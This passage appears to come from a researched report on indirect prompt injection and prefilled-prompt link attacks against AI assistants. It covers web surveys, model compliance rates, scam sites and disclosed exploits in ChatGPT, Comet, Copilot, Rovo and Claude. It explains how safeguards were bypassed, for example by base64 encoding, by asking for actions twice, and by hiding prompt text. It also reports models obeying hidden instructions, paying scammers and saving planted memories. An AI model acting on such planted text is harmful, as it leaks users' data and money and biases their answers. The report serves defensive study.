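Any of the three could have led to planted instructions, though some more directly than others. The altered OptinMonster script ran in people's browsers, so it could have added text for a sidebar assistant to read. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) points out that the major companies' AI crawlers don't run scripts, so the script would have been a poor way to reach them. The backdoors the attackers installed were more useful for reaching crawlers, because code on the server can change a page before anyone receives it. The Essential Plugin attackers already had working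 code that changed pages for Googlebot.

### How WordPress.org now screens updates

When Essential Plugin changed owners, WordPress.org didn't review the new owner or notify the sites using the plugins. It has since started delaying automatic updates to new releases for up to 24 hours while an AI agent scans the changes. Wordfence (2026) mentions the delay in a reply to a reader below its report on Advanced Responsive Video Embedder, a video plugin that had about 20,000 installations.

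On 28 July, someone added a backdoor to that plugin, probably after getting into the developer's account. Wordfence's AI agent found it in under two hours, and WordPress.org closed the plugin before automatic updates could deliver the bad version. The developer objected to Wordfence's advice to uninstall the plugin, because the backdoor had never reached users through automatic updates. Wordfence replied that some site owners might have updated by hand.

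According to *WordPress.org stoppt Hintertüren in sechs Plugins vor der Auslieferung* (Dobler, 2026), another attack used a hijacked developer account to put backdoors in six plugins. WordPress.org stopped it in November, before the plugins were delivered.

The delay would have given WordPress.org a chance to catch the Essential Plugin backdoor, which was in the plugin's public code for eight months. It wouldn't help with changes to a script or banner on the maker's own servers, or with paid plugins that companies distribute themselves. In April, attackers pushed a malicious version of Smart Slider 3 Pro through its maker's update system. Wordfence's *PSA* (2026) describes a similar attack on ShapedPlugin's paid plugins, which became known in June. *Rank Math PRO WordPress Plugin Compromised in Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports another in October, on a plugin for improving a site's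 search ranking.

### No documented attack on AI assistants so far

These attacks delivered spam and backdoors. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no documented case of a hijacked plugin planting instructions for AI assistants.

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for the technique, and *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. Search spam may be an easier business, though, for people who already know how to sell it.

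Khodayari and colleagues had warned that their survey could miss text shown only to AI agents. Chen and colleagues looked for such text in October 2026. They requested pages from the 10,000 most popular web domains, first identifying themselves as the Chrome browser and then using 15 other names, including those of ChatGPT's, Claude's and Perplexity's software. They got usable results for 4,705 sites.

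The most common difference was blocking, with about 21% of sites refusing a visitor identified as ChatGPT-User but admitting the same software when it was identified as Chrome. Another 5% or so sent a different page, usually for harmless reasons, such as serving a simpler version to any visitor that isn't a browser.

Only four sites had text that was addressed to AI systems and not sent to browsers. Three offered documentation or notes for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, added a bank's sponsored text to pages it sent to AI software, but not to those it sent to people or Googlebot. The researchers don't name the publisher, but they cite a report about *Time* magazine. They don't describe any of the four sites as hacked.

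This is the best evidence that such cloaking is rare, but it can't rule out a campaign through plugins. Even if none of the 4,705 sites was hacked this way, the true rate among similar sites could be as high as about one in 1,600. Popular sites may also have better security than the sites of small businesses, which often depend on free plugins.

Chen and colleagues could imitate the names of AI companies' software, but could not send requests from the companies' network addresses. Sucuri's *Malware Intercepts Googlebot via IP-Verified Conditional Logic* describes spam code that checks both. It sent any visitor claiming to be Googlebot from a non-Google address to the normal home page. Chen and colleagues would have missed code that did the same with ChatGPT's addresses in most of their study, though in a smaller test they had Anthropic's real software fetch 326 pages.

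### Plugins that owners might install on purpose

Some marketing plugins reportedly add hidden text for AI systems as their main selling point. BHGEO Research's *The WordPress Plugins Secretly Poisoning AI Memory* (2026) reports examining seven of them, sold outside the official directory. They supposedly insert invisible sentences telling AI systems to remember a brand as trustworthy, or add "Summarize with AI" buttons with prewritten prompts.

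The source is weak. It is anonymous, names only three of the plugins, and includes none of their code. Its installation figures, such as 2,400 sites for one plugin, are estimates with no stated method. It also promotes a scanner from the same website.

The claim is plausible, because a plugin like this would be easy to write and there is some demand for it. *Quick Tip*, from the marketing agency iPullRank, calls "adding text based on user agent" a viable tactic, although the agency's own proposal was to hide valuable content from AI systems. But the seven plugins remain an unconfirmed lead until someone publishes their code or finds their text on real sites.

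### What site owners can check

Updating or reinstalling a plugin isn't enough after an attack like these. Gridinsoft's *BdThemes Plugins Installed Backdoors Through a Poisoned API* (2026) notes that a freshly downloaded plugin can be clean while the rest of the site remains compromised. Ofonagoro (2026) gives Rank Math PRO users the same warning in *Malicious Rank Math PRO Update Could Leave WordPress Sites Backdoored*.

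The WordPress dashboard can be misleading too, because the attackers hid their plugins and accounts from it. Owners, or whoever hosts the site for them, should look at the server directly:

- Compare wp-config.php with an old backup. In the Essential Plugin case, the file grew from 3,345 to 9,540 bytes, and the extra code was on the same line as a normal command, where it was easy to miss.
- Look in the plugins folder for anything nobody remembers installing. The OptinMonster attackers used the names "Content Delivery Helper" and "Database Optimizer".
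- List the administrators from the database, and not from the dashboard's user page.
- Check the server's logs for connections to unfamiliar domains.

An owner who finds signs of a break-in should assume the attackers had full control. OptinMonster advises removing the rogue accounts and plugins and changing administrator and database passwords, other access keys and WordPress's security keys.

None of this shows what a crawler receives. The simplest test is to open the page's source code in a browser and search it for sentences that don't appear on the screen. This finds text hidden by styling but misses cloaked text, because the server still detects a browser and leaves that text out.

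The next test is to request the page under a crawler's name, which the developer tools in some browsers allow, and compare the result with the normal page. Pages often change between visits anyway, as headlines and adverts rotate. Chen and colleagues allowed for this by fetching each page at least twice as a browser (B₁ and B₂) and once under an AI system's name (A). They defined d as the share of five-word sequences that two copies do not have in common, and calculated:

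difference = min(d(B₁, A), d(B₂, A)) − d(B₁, B₂)

The researchers treated any d above 0.05 as a real difference. But a planted instruction can be too short to reach that threshold. Adding 20 words to a 2,000-word article changes d by only about 0.014, so they also counted words in sentences that appeared in neither browser copy. Site owners can check by eye for sentences that only the crawler's copy contains. A refusal or an error page is not a sign of hacking, since many sites deliberately block AI software.

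This test won't detect malware that checks network addresses, so the request has to come from the real crawler. Google's free Search Console shows site owners the code Googlebot received from a page. It would have exposed the address-checking malware that Sucuri found, which also sent its spam to Google's inspection tools.

To check what AI systems see, a site owner can ask several assistants to open the page and quote it in full. Using an account with no memories or connected services is safest, in case the page contains a planted instruction. A clean answer doesn't prove that the site is clean, because an assistant might leave out the planted text or quote an old stored copy of the page.

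## How often planted instructions appear on the public web, and how often models follow them

Researchers wrote most of the planted text described so far to test an attack. To find out how common planted instructions were on ordinary websites, Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million addresses. The pages belonged to 285 of 24.8 million hosts (roughly, separate websites).

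The invented example in the first section used a rate of one page in 1,000. The measured rate is about 120 times lower, although the search was bound to miss some kinds of text.

### How the researchers searched and checked

The pages came from Common Crawl, the public archive that Kaya and colleagues had used to count chatbot plugins. The researchers spent four weeks processing about half of the October 2025 edition.

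The researchers first collected prompt injection phrases, such as requests to ignore previous instructions, from research papers, company reports and public demonstrations. They then swapped in alternative words, such as "commands" for "instructions", which gave them 3,963 phrases. To search a billion pages, they used the Aho–Corasick algorithm, which looks for every phrase in a single pass through the text, because searching for each phrase in turn would have been far too slow.

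The search produced 27,860 matches, but fewer than half were real planted instructions. Articles about prompt injection usually quote an example, so a plain search finds many tutorials and news stories. The researchers grouped matches that had the same wording and surrounding code, then checked the groups by hand and opened typical pages in a browser. They kept a match only if the text worked as an instruction to an AI system and wasn't just quoting or describing one. This cut the number of hosts from 999 to 285.

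They accepted matches in HTTP headers without this inspection, because a phrase like that has no ordinary use in a header.

The team also found 3,312 instances through Censys and Shodan, which scan internet-connected servers. The rate of 8 per million excludes these instances because the researchers searched both services directly for the phrases and had no total number of pages to divide by.

### Who wrote the instructions

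| Who wrote the text | Instances | Share of instances | Pages | Hosts | Pages per host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site operators | 9,731 | 80.6% | 7,491 | 179 | 42 |
| People or businesses posting listings | 2,124 | 17.6% | 2,058 | 25 | 82 |
| Commenters and other visitors | 220 | 1.8% | 127 | 81 | 1.6 |

Site operators account for most of the instances, partly because an operator can add the same HTTP header to every page of a site with one change to the server's settings. More than half of the operators' instances were in HTTP headers.

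Comments and similar posts accounted for far fewer pages, just 127, or about one in every 9 million. But those pages were spread over 81 of the 285 hosts (28%), more than three times as many hosts as had planted text in listings. On each of those 81 hosts, someone who didn't run the site had managed to publish an instruction for AI systems. Many pages in the archive have no comment section, so the rate among pages that accept comments must be higher than one in 9 million.

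Some of the 220 instances were probably harmless. People on forums sometimes test whether a bot is running a suspicious account by replying to it and telling it to ignore its instructions and write a story. The researchers found 151 instances aimed at social media bots in their full collection.

Planted text tends to stay on a page. The researchers looked up older copies of the 9,676 pages in the Internet Archive, and 66% of the copies from a year earlier already contained the planted text. It was less common on the 10,000 most popular domains and most common on those ranked between 100,000 and a million. Someone who mostly asks an assistant about well-known sites should therefore encounter it less often than average.

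### Why so little of it tries to steal data

Khodayari and colleagues also sorted the instructions by purpose. Their counts for each purpose include the instances from Censys and Shodan, and one instruction can have several purposes.

The largest group, with 8,894 instances, is meant to disrupt any AI system that reads the page, usually by asking for junk such as random numbers. Another 4,093 are meant to protect content, for example by forbidding AI systems to train on it or reuse personal details. A further 3,096 are meant to expose bots, often by asking any AI that answers to include a particular word, and 1,521 are meant to promote a person, product or website.

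Thirteen try to obtain data. Nine of those ask for the system prompt, which leaves four that ask for other secrets.

Some disruption may be closer to defence, although the researchers class it as offensive and it does attack the AI system. Its main targets were crawlers and other programs that collect text in bulk, and most of the people who wrote the instructions were site operators. Many operators already use a robots.txt file to tell automated visitors which pages to avoid, but AI crawlers don't always obey it. An operator who asks for random numbers may be trying to spoil data that someone is taking without permission.

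Planted text on a public page is also poorly suited to stealing data. Most automated visitors probably don't have a user's private data in their context. The attacker also needs a way to get the data out, but doesn't know which assistant will read the page next or what tools it will have. Tenable and Brave each built their attacks around one product for this reason.

Careful attackers might also avoid the phrases that the researchers searched for. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the instances tell the model to abandon its current task, but that is largely because they searched for wording of this kind. Their search could easily have missed an instruction written like a product safety notice.

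A newer survey also found few attacks among a lot of harmless text. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) examined 217 million responses from the September 2026 Common Crawl and found 7,959 sites with headers written for AI systems. On 7,271 of them, a header only pointed to another resource, usually a file that describes the site for AI readers. Thirty sites sent injection attempts, and 22 of those were pranks.

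### How often models followed the text

To test how models respond to such text, Khodayari and colleagues randomly picked 100 different planted instructions, each with a page that contained it. They asked 13 models, including versions of Llama, Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek and GPT, to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in the four formats described in the first section, for a total of 5,200 runs. The researchers read every response.

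The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

| Page format | Followed the planted text | Failed with an error | Followed, among runs without an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| Snapshot of the page in a browser | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

Some of the low rates are too low because many HTML and raw-response runs failed on overlong pages. But excluding the failed runs raises the HTML rate only from 1.1% to 1.4%. Even if models had followed the planted instructions in 3.9% of the failed runs, as they did with plain text, the HTML rate would be about 1.9%. The snapshots make the fairest comparison with plain text because they rarely caused errors, and their rate was still less than a third of the plain-text rate.

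Page structure probably helps because, unlike plain text, it contains evidence about where a sentence came from. HTML can show that a sentence is inside a comment or a box one pixel wide, and a raw response can show that it is the value of a header called "X-AI".

The rates may also differ between formats because the formats don't all contain the same planted text. Only the raw response includes headers, and a snapshot may leave out elements that the browser doesn't display, so in some runs the model may never have received the instruction. If so, models follow the instructions they receive more often than some of the table's rates suggest, and the formats differ for reasons other than how well the model understood the page.

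Keeping the structure may also do little about instructions planted in comments and reviews. It helps mainly by revealing hidden text, and about 87% of the instances in the full collection were invisible to human visitors. But a customer review is visible, so its markup looks normal. A developer who passes structured pages to a model would still need to mark which parts came from visitors.

Small open models followed the text most often, in 4.2% of all their runs and 8.0% of those with plain text. For medium and large open models and commercial models, the plain-text figure was between 2.4% and 3.4%. Small models don't always do worse, though, as GPT-5-Nano's result in the *INFUSE* benchmark showed.

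Commercial models pointed out the planted text in about a quarter of their runs, and small models in about one in twenty. In six runs, a model identified the instruction as an injection but still followed it, in one case by switching to German.

Multiplying the two main results gives a rough estimate of the background risk. Out of a billion random pages summarised as plain text, about 8,000 would contain planted text, and a model would follow it on about 300. In most of those 300 cases, the user would get random numbers or an unwanted story. This calculation doesn't apply to users an attacker sends to a particular page, because the attacker can make sure it contains planted text.

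The 3.9% also comes from fixed text that nobody had adjusted to the tested models. Attackers who can revise their wording after each failure succeed much more often, as they did in *BrowseSafe++*.

### A fake page about bin collections

Saxton's council page, mentioned in the previous section, is a small example of how format determines which instructions reach an assistant. He hid six instructions on a page about bin collections, using a different technique for each. The instructions were to write a file, run a command, create a task, email his configuration files to an outside address, start another agent, and tell him that a £52 subscription was free.

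Two of the six planted instructions never reached the model, because the text-extraction software dropped the HTML comment and the image description that contained them. The other four reached it looking the same as on the days they were collected.

Saxton asked about the bins from his phone, through a setup like the one that runs his scheduled jobs, and through a research agent that could run commands and create tasks. Each time, the assistant gave the right price, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and did not act on them. He then checked for new files, tasks, emails and agents and found none.

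Three runs on one page are weak evidence about how often a model fails. A model that obeyed planted instructions half the time would pass all three runs one time in eight. Saxton doesn't rely on the result. In his system, a separate program blocks any part that has read a web page from writing, sending or running anything, whatever the model decides.

The user's request can also make a model more likely to follow planted instructions. Andrews tested whether three Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, would follow instructions planted in HTTP headers. The models normally noticed the instructions but ignored them. But when the user had asked them to do whatever the site said, they complied in seven of nine runs. A developer might well write a prompt like that for an agent following a website's setup guide.

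### What the survey could have missed

Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound. They searched for known English phrases, so they could have missed instructions in other languages, in code or in new wording. They also searched only text, which excludes instructions inside images like the ones Brave used against Comet.

Common Crawl also archives only what a visitor can see without logging in, so it leaves out private groups, customer accounts and most of the large social networks. Strangers write a great deal in these places, and an agentic browser may be logged in to them. The archive would miss cloaked text too, although Chen and colleagues found very little of it on popular sites.

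The experiment tested only whether a page could change a summary, and the models had no tools to misuse. A complete agent might follow planted instructions less often, because its developer has added checks, or more often, because its task takes many steps and gives it more reasons to act on what it reads. A survey of web pages also cannot show how often a planted review ends up in a shop chatbot's stored knowledge, which Kaya and colleagues tested separately.

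### Google's 32% rise

In April 2026, Google published findings from its own search of Common Crawl. Software looked for popular injection phrases, Gemini judged whether each one seemed out of place on its page, and people reviewed the results. Google found 32% more malicious cases in the February 2026 crawl than in the November 2025 one.

Google gave no totals, so the 32% rise could mean a few more pages or thousands. The figure counts pages with malicious text, not successful attacks. It also covers only three months, and a handful of sites that put the same text on every page could change it substantially.

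The examples were mostly crude. Google found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and instructions meant to keep AI systems away. One site's instructions were meant to send them to a page that never finished loading. A few sites contained instructions to steal data, and the example Google published was a website author's experiment. Several sites contained commands to delete all the files on a user's computer, which Google thought unlikely to succeed. Google saw little sign of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

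Google nevertheless expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents can now do more, which makes them more valuable targets, and because attackers can use AI to automate their work. The reasoning is sound, but this is a forecast. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which covers Google's findings, describes the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents. That wording is strong, given that the best available count is 8 pages per million.

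### A scam advert and other cases from Unit 42

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) gives more detail about individual sites. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, drew on the company's own monitoring data.

Its main case is a page that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 attempts to make an AI system approve the advert, of which only one had to succeed. The attacker hid the attempts in many ways, including transparent text, text in several languages and text that a script assembled after the page loaded.

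Unit 42 believes this was the first reported real-world attack on an AI system that reviews adverts, but it knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a system in use.

The report describes twelve more cases. An imitation of a betting site had a footer line recommending it as the official one. Other sites carried instructions for agents to donate, buy a pair of running shoes or send $5,000 through PayPal. Instructions on a Costa Rican spa's site called for only positive reviews, and those on a personal blog called for the word "cabbage" five million times.

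Unit 42 rates each case by the harm it would do if it worked. A hidden line telling an agent to delete its database is therefore "critical", even if its author meant it as a joke and no agent would obey it. Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2% of the intentions Unit 42 recorded, second to requests for irrelevant output, at 28.6%. Google had seen similar commands and treated most of them as experiments or pranks. Unit 42's statement that attackers are "actively" weaponising the technique fairly describes the scam advert, but fits the cabbage example less well.

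The two datasets differ in how often the instructions were hidden. Unit 42 found that 37.8% of the instructions in its data used ordinary visible text, while Khodayari and colleagues could confirm only 236 visible instances out of 15,387 (1.5%). They used different sources and methods, so both figures could be right. If Unit 42's data are closer to what attackers do, a filter that removes only hidden text would miss more than a third of the instructions.

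### The payment scams that Zscaler tested

The cryptocurrency scams that Mascellino reported come from research by the security company Zscaler, which found two campaigns.

In the first, the attacker built a website that looked like documentation for programming software and filled it with keywords to rank well in searches. A developer's AI agent looking for help with an error would find hidden text presenting a $3 licence key as the fix. The attacker repeated this claim in the page's structured data, the fixed-format information that helps search engines interpret a page. The agent could pay by card or send a small amount of the cryptocurrency ether, and the site would then generate a fake key.

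Asking for $3 is a better tactic than asking for $5,000 because a small charge may not trigger a spending limit. Developers often need a key to use someone else's software, so paying for one also looks like part of the task.

Zscaler gave an agent a simulated payment tool and tested the site on 26 models. Four paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent had no spending limit and no real money. The tests measured which models would pay under these permissive conditions, not the "measurable real-world impact" that the company says they demonstrate.

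The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the scam asked for, so Zscaler suggests that the attacker had previously used the wallet for something else. The site also showed its payment options to human visitors, so even a payment of the right size wouldn't prove that an AI agent had sent it.

The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency investments. Hidden text told AI systems to treat the fake site as the official one and rank it first. None of the 26 models was fooled when it could compare the fake site with the real one. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake site when it appeared among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the fake site when it was the only source. An assistant that looks up a company's known web address before judging a page would have a good chance of avoiding this mistake.

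Zscaler linked the payment scam to ten websites through one GitHub account. One of those sites is the running-shoe site in Unit 42's report, so adding the two companies' cases would count the same attacker twice.

### Attempts that became losses in the retelling

OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident database, states that the two campaigns caused "financial losses". But Zscaler's report documents real scam sites and simulated payments, and identifies no victim. An earlier OECD entry, on Radware's ChatGPT research, made a similar mistake by describing a test as a theft.

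Google and Unit 42 don't identify anyone who lost money or data to a planted instruction on a web page. Such losses would be hard to spot. A person whose agent spent $3 on a useless key might never look into it, and an investigator would need a record of what the agent had read. The lack of confirmed losses is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a crime that victims usually notice.

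Criminals do seem to expect some profit. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, the research behind Underhill's account of criminal tools, reports that people on closed forums are developing and advertising products for indirect prompt injection. These adverts don't prove that the tools work or that anyone has bought them. Some of the methods they discuss on the forums use calendar invitations and malicious online adverts, which a survey of archived web pages would mostly miss.

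## Links that people are persuaded to click or paste into an assistant

The survey's rate of 8 pages per million doesn't apply when an attacker sends someone a link to a planted page. With some links, the attacker doesn't need a planted page, because the address itself can contain the prompt.

People can help such an attacker in four ways, which give them different chances to notice that something is wrong.

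| What the user does | What the user sees | Where the attacker's text enters |
|---|---|---|
| Pastes a page's address into an assistant | An ordinary web address, then an answer about the page | In the page, which the assistant reads as tool output |
| Clicks a prefilled-prompt link | A link or button, then the assistant with a prompt in the box or already sent | In the link's address, which becomes the user's message |
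| Pastes a prompt that someone else wrote | The prompt, or as much of it as they read | In the user's message |
| Clicks a link that a manipulated assistant displays | A link in an answer that otherwise looks normal | In a page the assistant read earlier, and then on the site the link opens |

A prefilled-prompt link opens an assistant with a prompt already entered, and sometimes already submitted. Most large assistants support these links as a convenience.

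Developers train models to distrust instructions in tool output, which helps when a user pastes the address of a hostile page. The same training works against a user who clicks a prefilled-prompt link or pastes a stranger's prompt, because the attacker's text arrives in the user role, whose instructions the model is supposed to follow.

### Twelve assistants and a pair of invented earbuds

Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* describes a June 2026 test of what happens when people paste a web address into an assistant. The testers made up a brand of wireless earbuds and wrote a fake review page for it. They hid a note far off the left edge of the screen, where no visitor would see it, and used it to ask AI assistants to call the earbuds the best available and end the answer with a code. Each assistant got its own copy of the page with its own code, and the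 server logged every visit.

They pasted the addresses into 12 assistants and asked what a buyer should know.

| Result | Assistants |
|---|---|
| Opened the page and followed the hidden instruction | Mistral |
| Opened the page and warned the user about the instruction | Claude, Grok, Kimi |
| Opened the page and neither followed nor mentioned the instruction | Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen, ERNIE |
| Opened the page but told the user it couldn't | Perplexity |
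| Never opened the page | ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Meta AI |

Mistral's answer summarised the page sensibly, including complaints about the battery, then added the praise and the code. Only the hidden note contained that code, so the note almost certainly influenced the answer.

The other results are harder to interpret. Eleven assistants had one run each and Perplexity had two, so an assistant that obeys half the time could easily have looked safe. ChatGPT never opened the page, so the test doesn't show whether it would have followed the note. The four assistants that ignored the note may never have received it, because some extraction software drops hidden text and the server log shows only that their software fetched the page.

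The note was also deliberately obvious and openly addressed AI assistants. Search Engine World points out that a real attacker would probably write something subtler. The fact that one of the 12 assistants obeyed is therefore a poor estimate of the general risk, but it shows that the crudest version still worked on a major product in 2026.

The page had a second trap, a visible but unsupported claim that the earbuds stop holding a charge after about three months. Of the eight assistants that answered from the page, four (Gemini, Mistral, Qwen and ERNIE) repeated the claim as fact. Someone who only wants to discredit a competitor's product may therefore not need prompt injection.

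A link pasted into an assistant can also affect its later answers. In *CoSnitch* (2026), researchers at the data-security company Varonis asked Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant, to summarise a page they had prepared. Copilot gave a normal-looking summary but also saved the page's hidden instruction in its memory. In one example, the saved text made Copilot treat a known software flaw as harmless. Microsoft released fixes on 18 August 2026.

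### ChatGPT's address parameter

Web addresses often end with parameters, which are named pieces of information for the site. The address of a search results page, for instance, usually contains the search terms. Several assistants use a parameter called "q" to fill in the prompt.

In 2025, Tenable found that opening a ChatGPT link with a prompt in its address submitted the prompt without asking the user to confirm. Its advisory includes an example prompt that makes ChatGPT answer only "yes" from then on and save that rule in its memory. A user who clicked the link would see the prompt in the chat only after ChatGPT had started to act on it.

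An attacker could put the real instructions on a web page and have the link's prompt ask only for a summary of that page, so anyone who checked the link would see an ordinary request. Other parameters let the attacker switch on web search and choose the model, including whichever available one was easiest to fool.

In July, after its first fix had failed, OpenAI added a protection that relies on Sec-Fetch-Site, a header the browser sends to indicate whether a request came from the same site, a different site, or directly from the user. ChatGPT can then presumably hold back a prompt when the click came from a different site. This is a sturdier defence than more training would be because it doesn't require the model to recognise a bad prompt.

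### The crafted link that emptied Comet's memory

LayerX found a similar weakness in Perplexity's Comet browser and published it in October 2025. LayerX's attack required only a link, whereas Brave's earlier attack on Comet relied on a hostile comment on a page.

The address contained a prompt and a parameter called "collection". When LayerX gave this parameter a value that Perplexity didn't recognise, the assistant searched its memory of the user instead of the web. That memory could include emails the assistant had helped to write and meetings it had arranged. The prompt included instructions to encode what the assistant found and send it to the attacker's server. In two demonstrations, the researchers took emails and calendar invitations from connected accounts.

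Perplexity had a safeguard against sending out sensitive data, but LayerX got past it with base64, a standard way of rewriting any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Anyone can easily reverse it. The safeguard apparently checked for data that resembled an email or a password, so it missed the same data in base64. Filters that search for sensitive words usually have this problem when the attacker can tell the model how to write its output.

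LayerX reported the attack on 27 August 2025. LayerX says that Perplexity saw no security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable". A Perplexity spokesperson told Perrigo (2025), for the *TIME* article *Why AI Browsers Like Perplexity’s Comet Could Make the Web Riskier*, that the report was poorly worded, that LayerX hadn't answered requests for clarification, and that Perplexity later found the problem independently and patched it. The spokesperson also said that nobody had exploited it.

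In both accounts, Perplexity initially rejected the report. They differ on who was at fault for that, and neither side published the correspondence. The patch is some evidence that the problem was real, whatever the quality of the report.

### The same flaw in Copilot, Rovo and Claude

Security researchers kept finding links of this kind in 2026. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes one that worked on Copilot Personal. The victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address, and Copilot ran the prompt contained in the link.

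A safeguard removed private information from the addresses Copilot fetched, but only on the first attempt. The researchers therefore asked Copilot to do everything twice. It removed a test phrase from the address on the first try and sent the phrase to their server on the second.

The server could then reply with further instructions, each to collect something else, such as the user's location or a summary of their last conversation. A victim couldn't have learned from the original prompt what the attacker had taken, because most of the instructions came later. Closing the tab didn't stop the process. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by late January.

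It did not affect the version of Copilot that Microsoft sells to organisations, but Varonis later found a related flaw in that version, called SearchLeak. One click could expose emails, security codes and files. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical and fixed it.

CoSnitch, the research that also covered pasted addresses, describes another malicious link for Copilot Personal. By then, the "q" parameter only filled in the prompt, and the user had to press Enter to submit it. The researchers asked Copilot why a link couldn't submit a prompt automatically, and kept questioning its explanations until it mentioned an undocumented parameter that it said Microsoft had disabled. The parameter still worked, and they used it to read a test email containing a password. Varonis reported the flaw to Microsoft in December 2025, about eight months before the fix, and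 has seen no evidence that anyone else used it.

Rovo, an assistant from the workplace-software company Atlassian, had the same weakness. According to Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026), a single click made it follow a link's instructions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* adds that nothing in the chat showed that the first prompt had come from a link. Atlassian's site filled in the victim's organisation, so an attacker didn't need to know it.

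Most of these attacks would have failed if the assistant had waited for the user to press Enter, provided that the user could see the whole prompt. *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) describes a case from the security company Oasis Security in which a link to Claude's website filled the input box with what looked like a normal request. Certain HTML tags hid the rest of the prompt, so users who pressed Enter also submitted instructions they could not see.

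Those instructions had Claude search the user's past conversations, write the interesting parts to a file and upload it. Claude's code-running tool could connect to very few outside addresses, including Anthropic's service for developers. The researchers included a key to their own Anthropic account in the prompt, so the file went to that account. Tenable had used Bing in a similar way, and Brave had used Reddit. In each case the assistant had good reason to trust the destination, but the attacker could use it too.

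Oasis also found a way to deliver the link through Google Ads. Addresses on claude.com could forward visitors anywhere, so an advertisement could show Anthropic's real domain but lead to the attacker's link. Google lets advertisers target particular industries, places and lists of email addresses. Anthropic fixed the invisible prompts before Oasis published its findings in March 2026, but was still working on the other two problems in May.

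*PromptFiction* (Luz, 2026) reports a more serious version in Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop app. Clicking a crafted link opened the app and immediately submitted the prompt. The visible part could be a request for help planning a trip, with the rest collapsed out of sight below it. On computers set up for programming, the prompt could cause the attacker's code to run.

Since the fix, Claude Desktop leaves such a prompt in the input box until the user sends it. This is a large improvement, but it depends on people reading a long prompt to the end before they send it.

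### "Summarize with AI" buttons

The links described so far were researchers' demonstrations. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that ordinary companies were using prefilled-prompt links to influence what AI assistants recommend.

A reader of a company's blog sees a button labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking it opens the reader's assistant with a prompt to summarise the article, as the reader wanted. The prompt also contains an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source, or as the best place to go for a particular subject. If the assistant saves this in its memory, it could bias the assistant's answers weeks later, when the reader asks about something else.

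Microsoft looked at links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days. It found about 50 different prompts of this kind (the report gives both "50" and "over 50") from 31 companies in 14 industries, including a security company. Several concerned health or finance, where a biased answer could do serious damage. The most aggressive put whole passages of marketing copy into the assistant's memory, including lists of product features.

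These are real attempts by businesses, so they are better evidence of misuse than most cases in this field. But Microsoft counted prompts and companies. It did not report how many people clicked, how often an assistant saved the memory, or whether a saved memory changed any later recommendation. Its story about a finance chief who signs a large contract on a poisoned assistant's advice is hypothetical. In a demonstration with an invented website, an assistant did list the site among its memories as a trusted source.

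Whether these attacks worked also depended on the assistant and changed over time. Microsoft says it could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviour in Copilot, although Varonis could still write to Copilot's memory by another method until August.

Microsoft traced the trend to free tools that make the buttons easy to add, including a package of ready-made code called CiteMET, whose promoters advertise a way to "build presence in AI memory". It also mentions website plugins that add the buttons. This gives some support to BHGEO Research's anonymous report that marketing plugins add such buttons, but not to its claims about invisible sentences.

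The button offers a summary and doesn't mention memory, so the assistant follows an instruction that its user never meant to give. That fits the definition of prompt injection, and a company would have little reason to hide the request if it expected readers to agree. Whether to call it an attack is partly a matter of labels, since the companies didn't steal anything and a reader can find the whole prompt in the chat after clicking.

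#### How a trusted site can lend its trust to commenters

Microsoft also warns that once an assistant has a stored note that a site is authoritative, it may trust everything on the site, including what strangers post there. Many of the companies' sites have comments or forums, and the companies probably didn't intend this side effect.

Microsoft didn't test this, but it's plausible, at least in ChatGPT, where memories are part of the system prompt and so take priority over anything on a web page. A memory about trusting a site's facts shouldn't count as permission to follow its instructions, but a model could confuse the two, especially if its software has merged the article and the comments into one block of text.

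A company's marketing button could therefore make its readers easier targets for anyone with an account on its forum. The company would gain a small advantage in recommendations, and its readers wouldn't know about the extra risk.

#### Finding and removing the memories

Users can hover over a button to see its address, although a long encoded prompt is hard to read that way. Reviewing the assistant's saved memories and deleting suspicious ones is more useful, since it also removes entries that came from a web page.

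Microsoft supplies organisations with searches that find links to AI assistants with words such as "remember", "trusted" or "cite" in the prompt. These should catch the wording that companies use now. They would miss a prompt in another language, or one that only asks for a summary of a page that contains the real instruction.

### Prompts that people copy from strangers

People also share prompts as text, for example to improve a CV or plan a diet, and a user can paste in one that contains malicious instructions. Greshake and colleagues listed this as user-driven injection in 2023. Microsoft names it as a third way to tamper with an assistant's memory, besides links and planted text, but every case it counted used a link.

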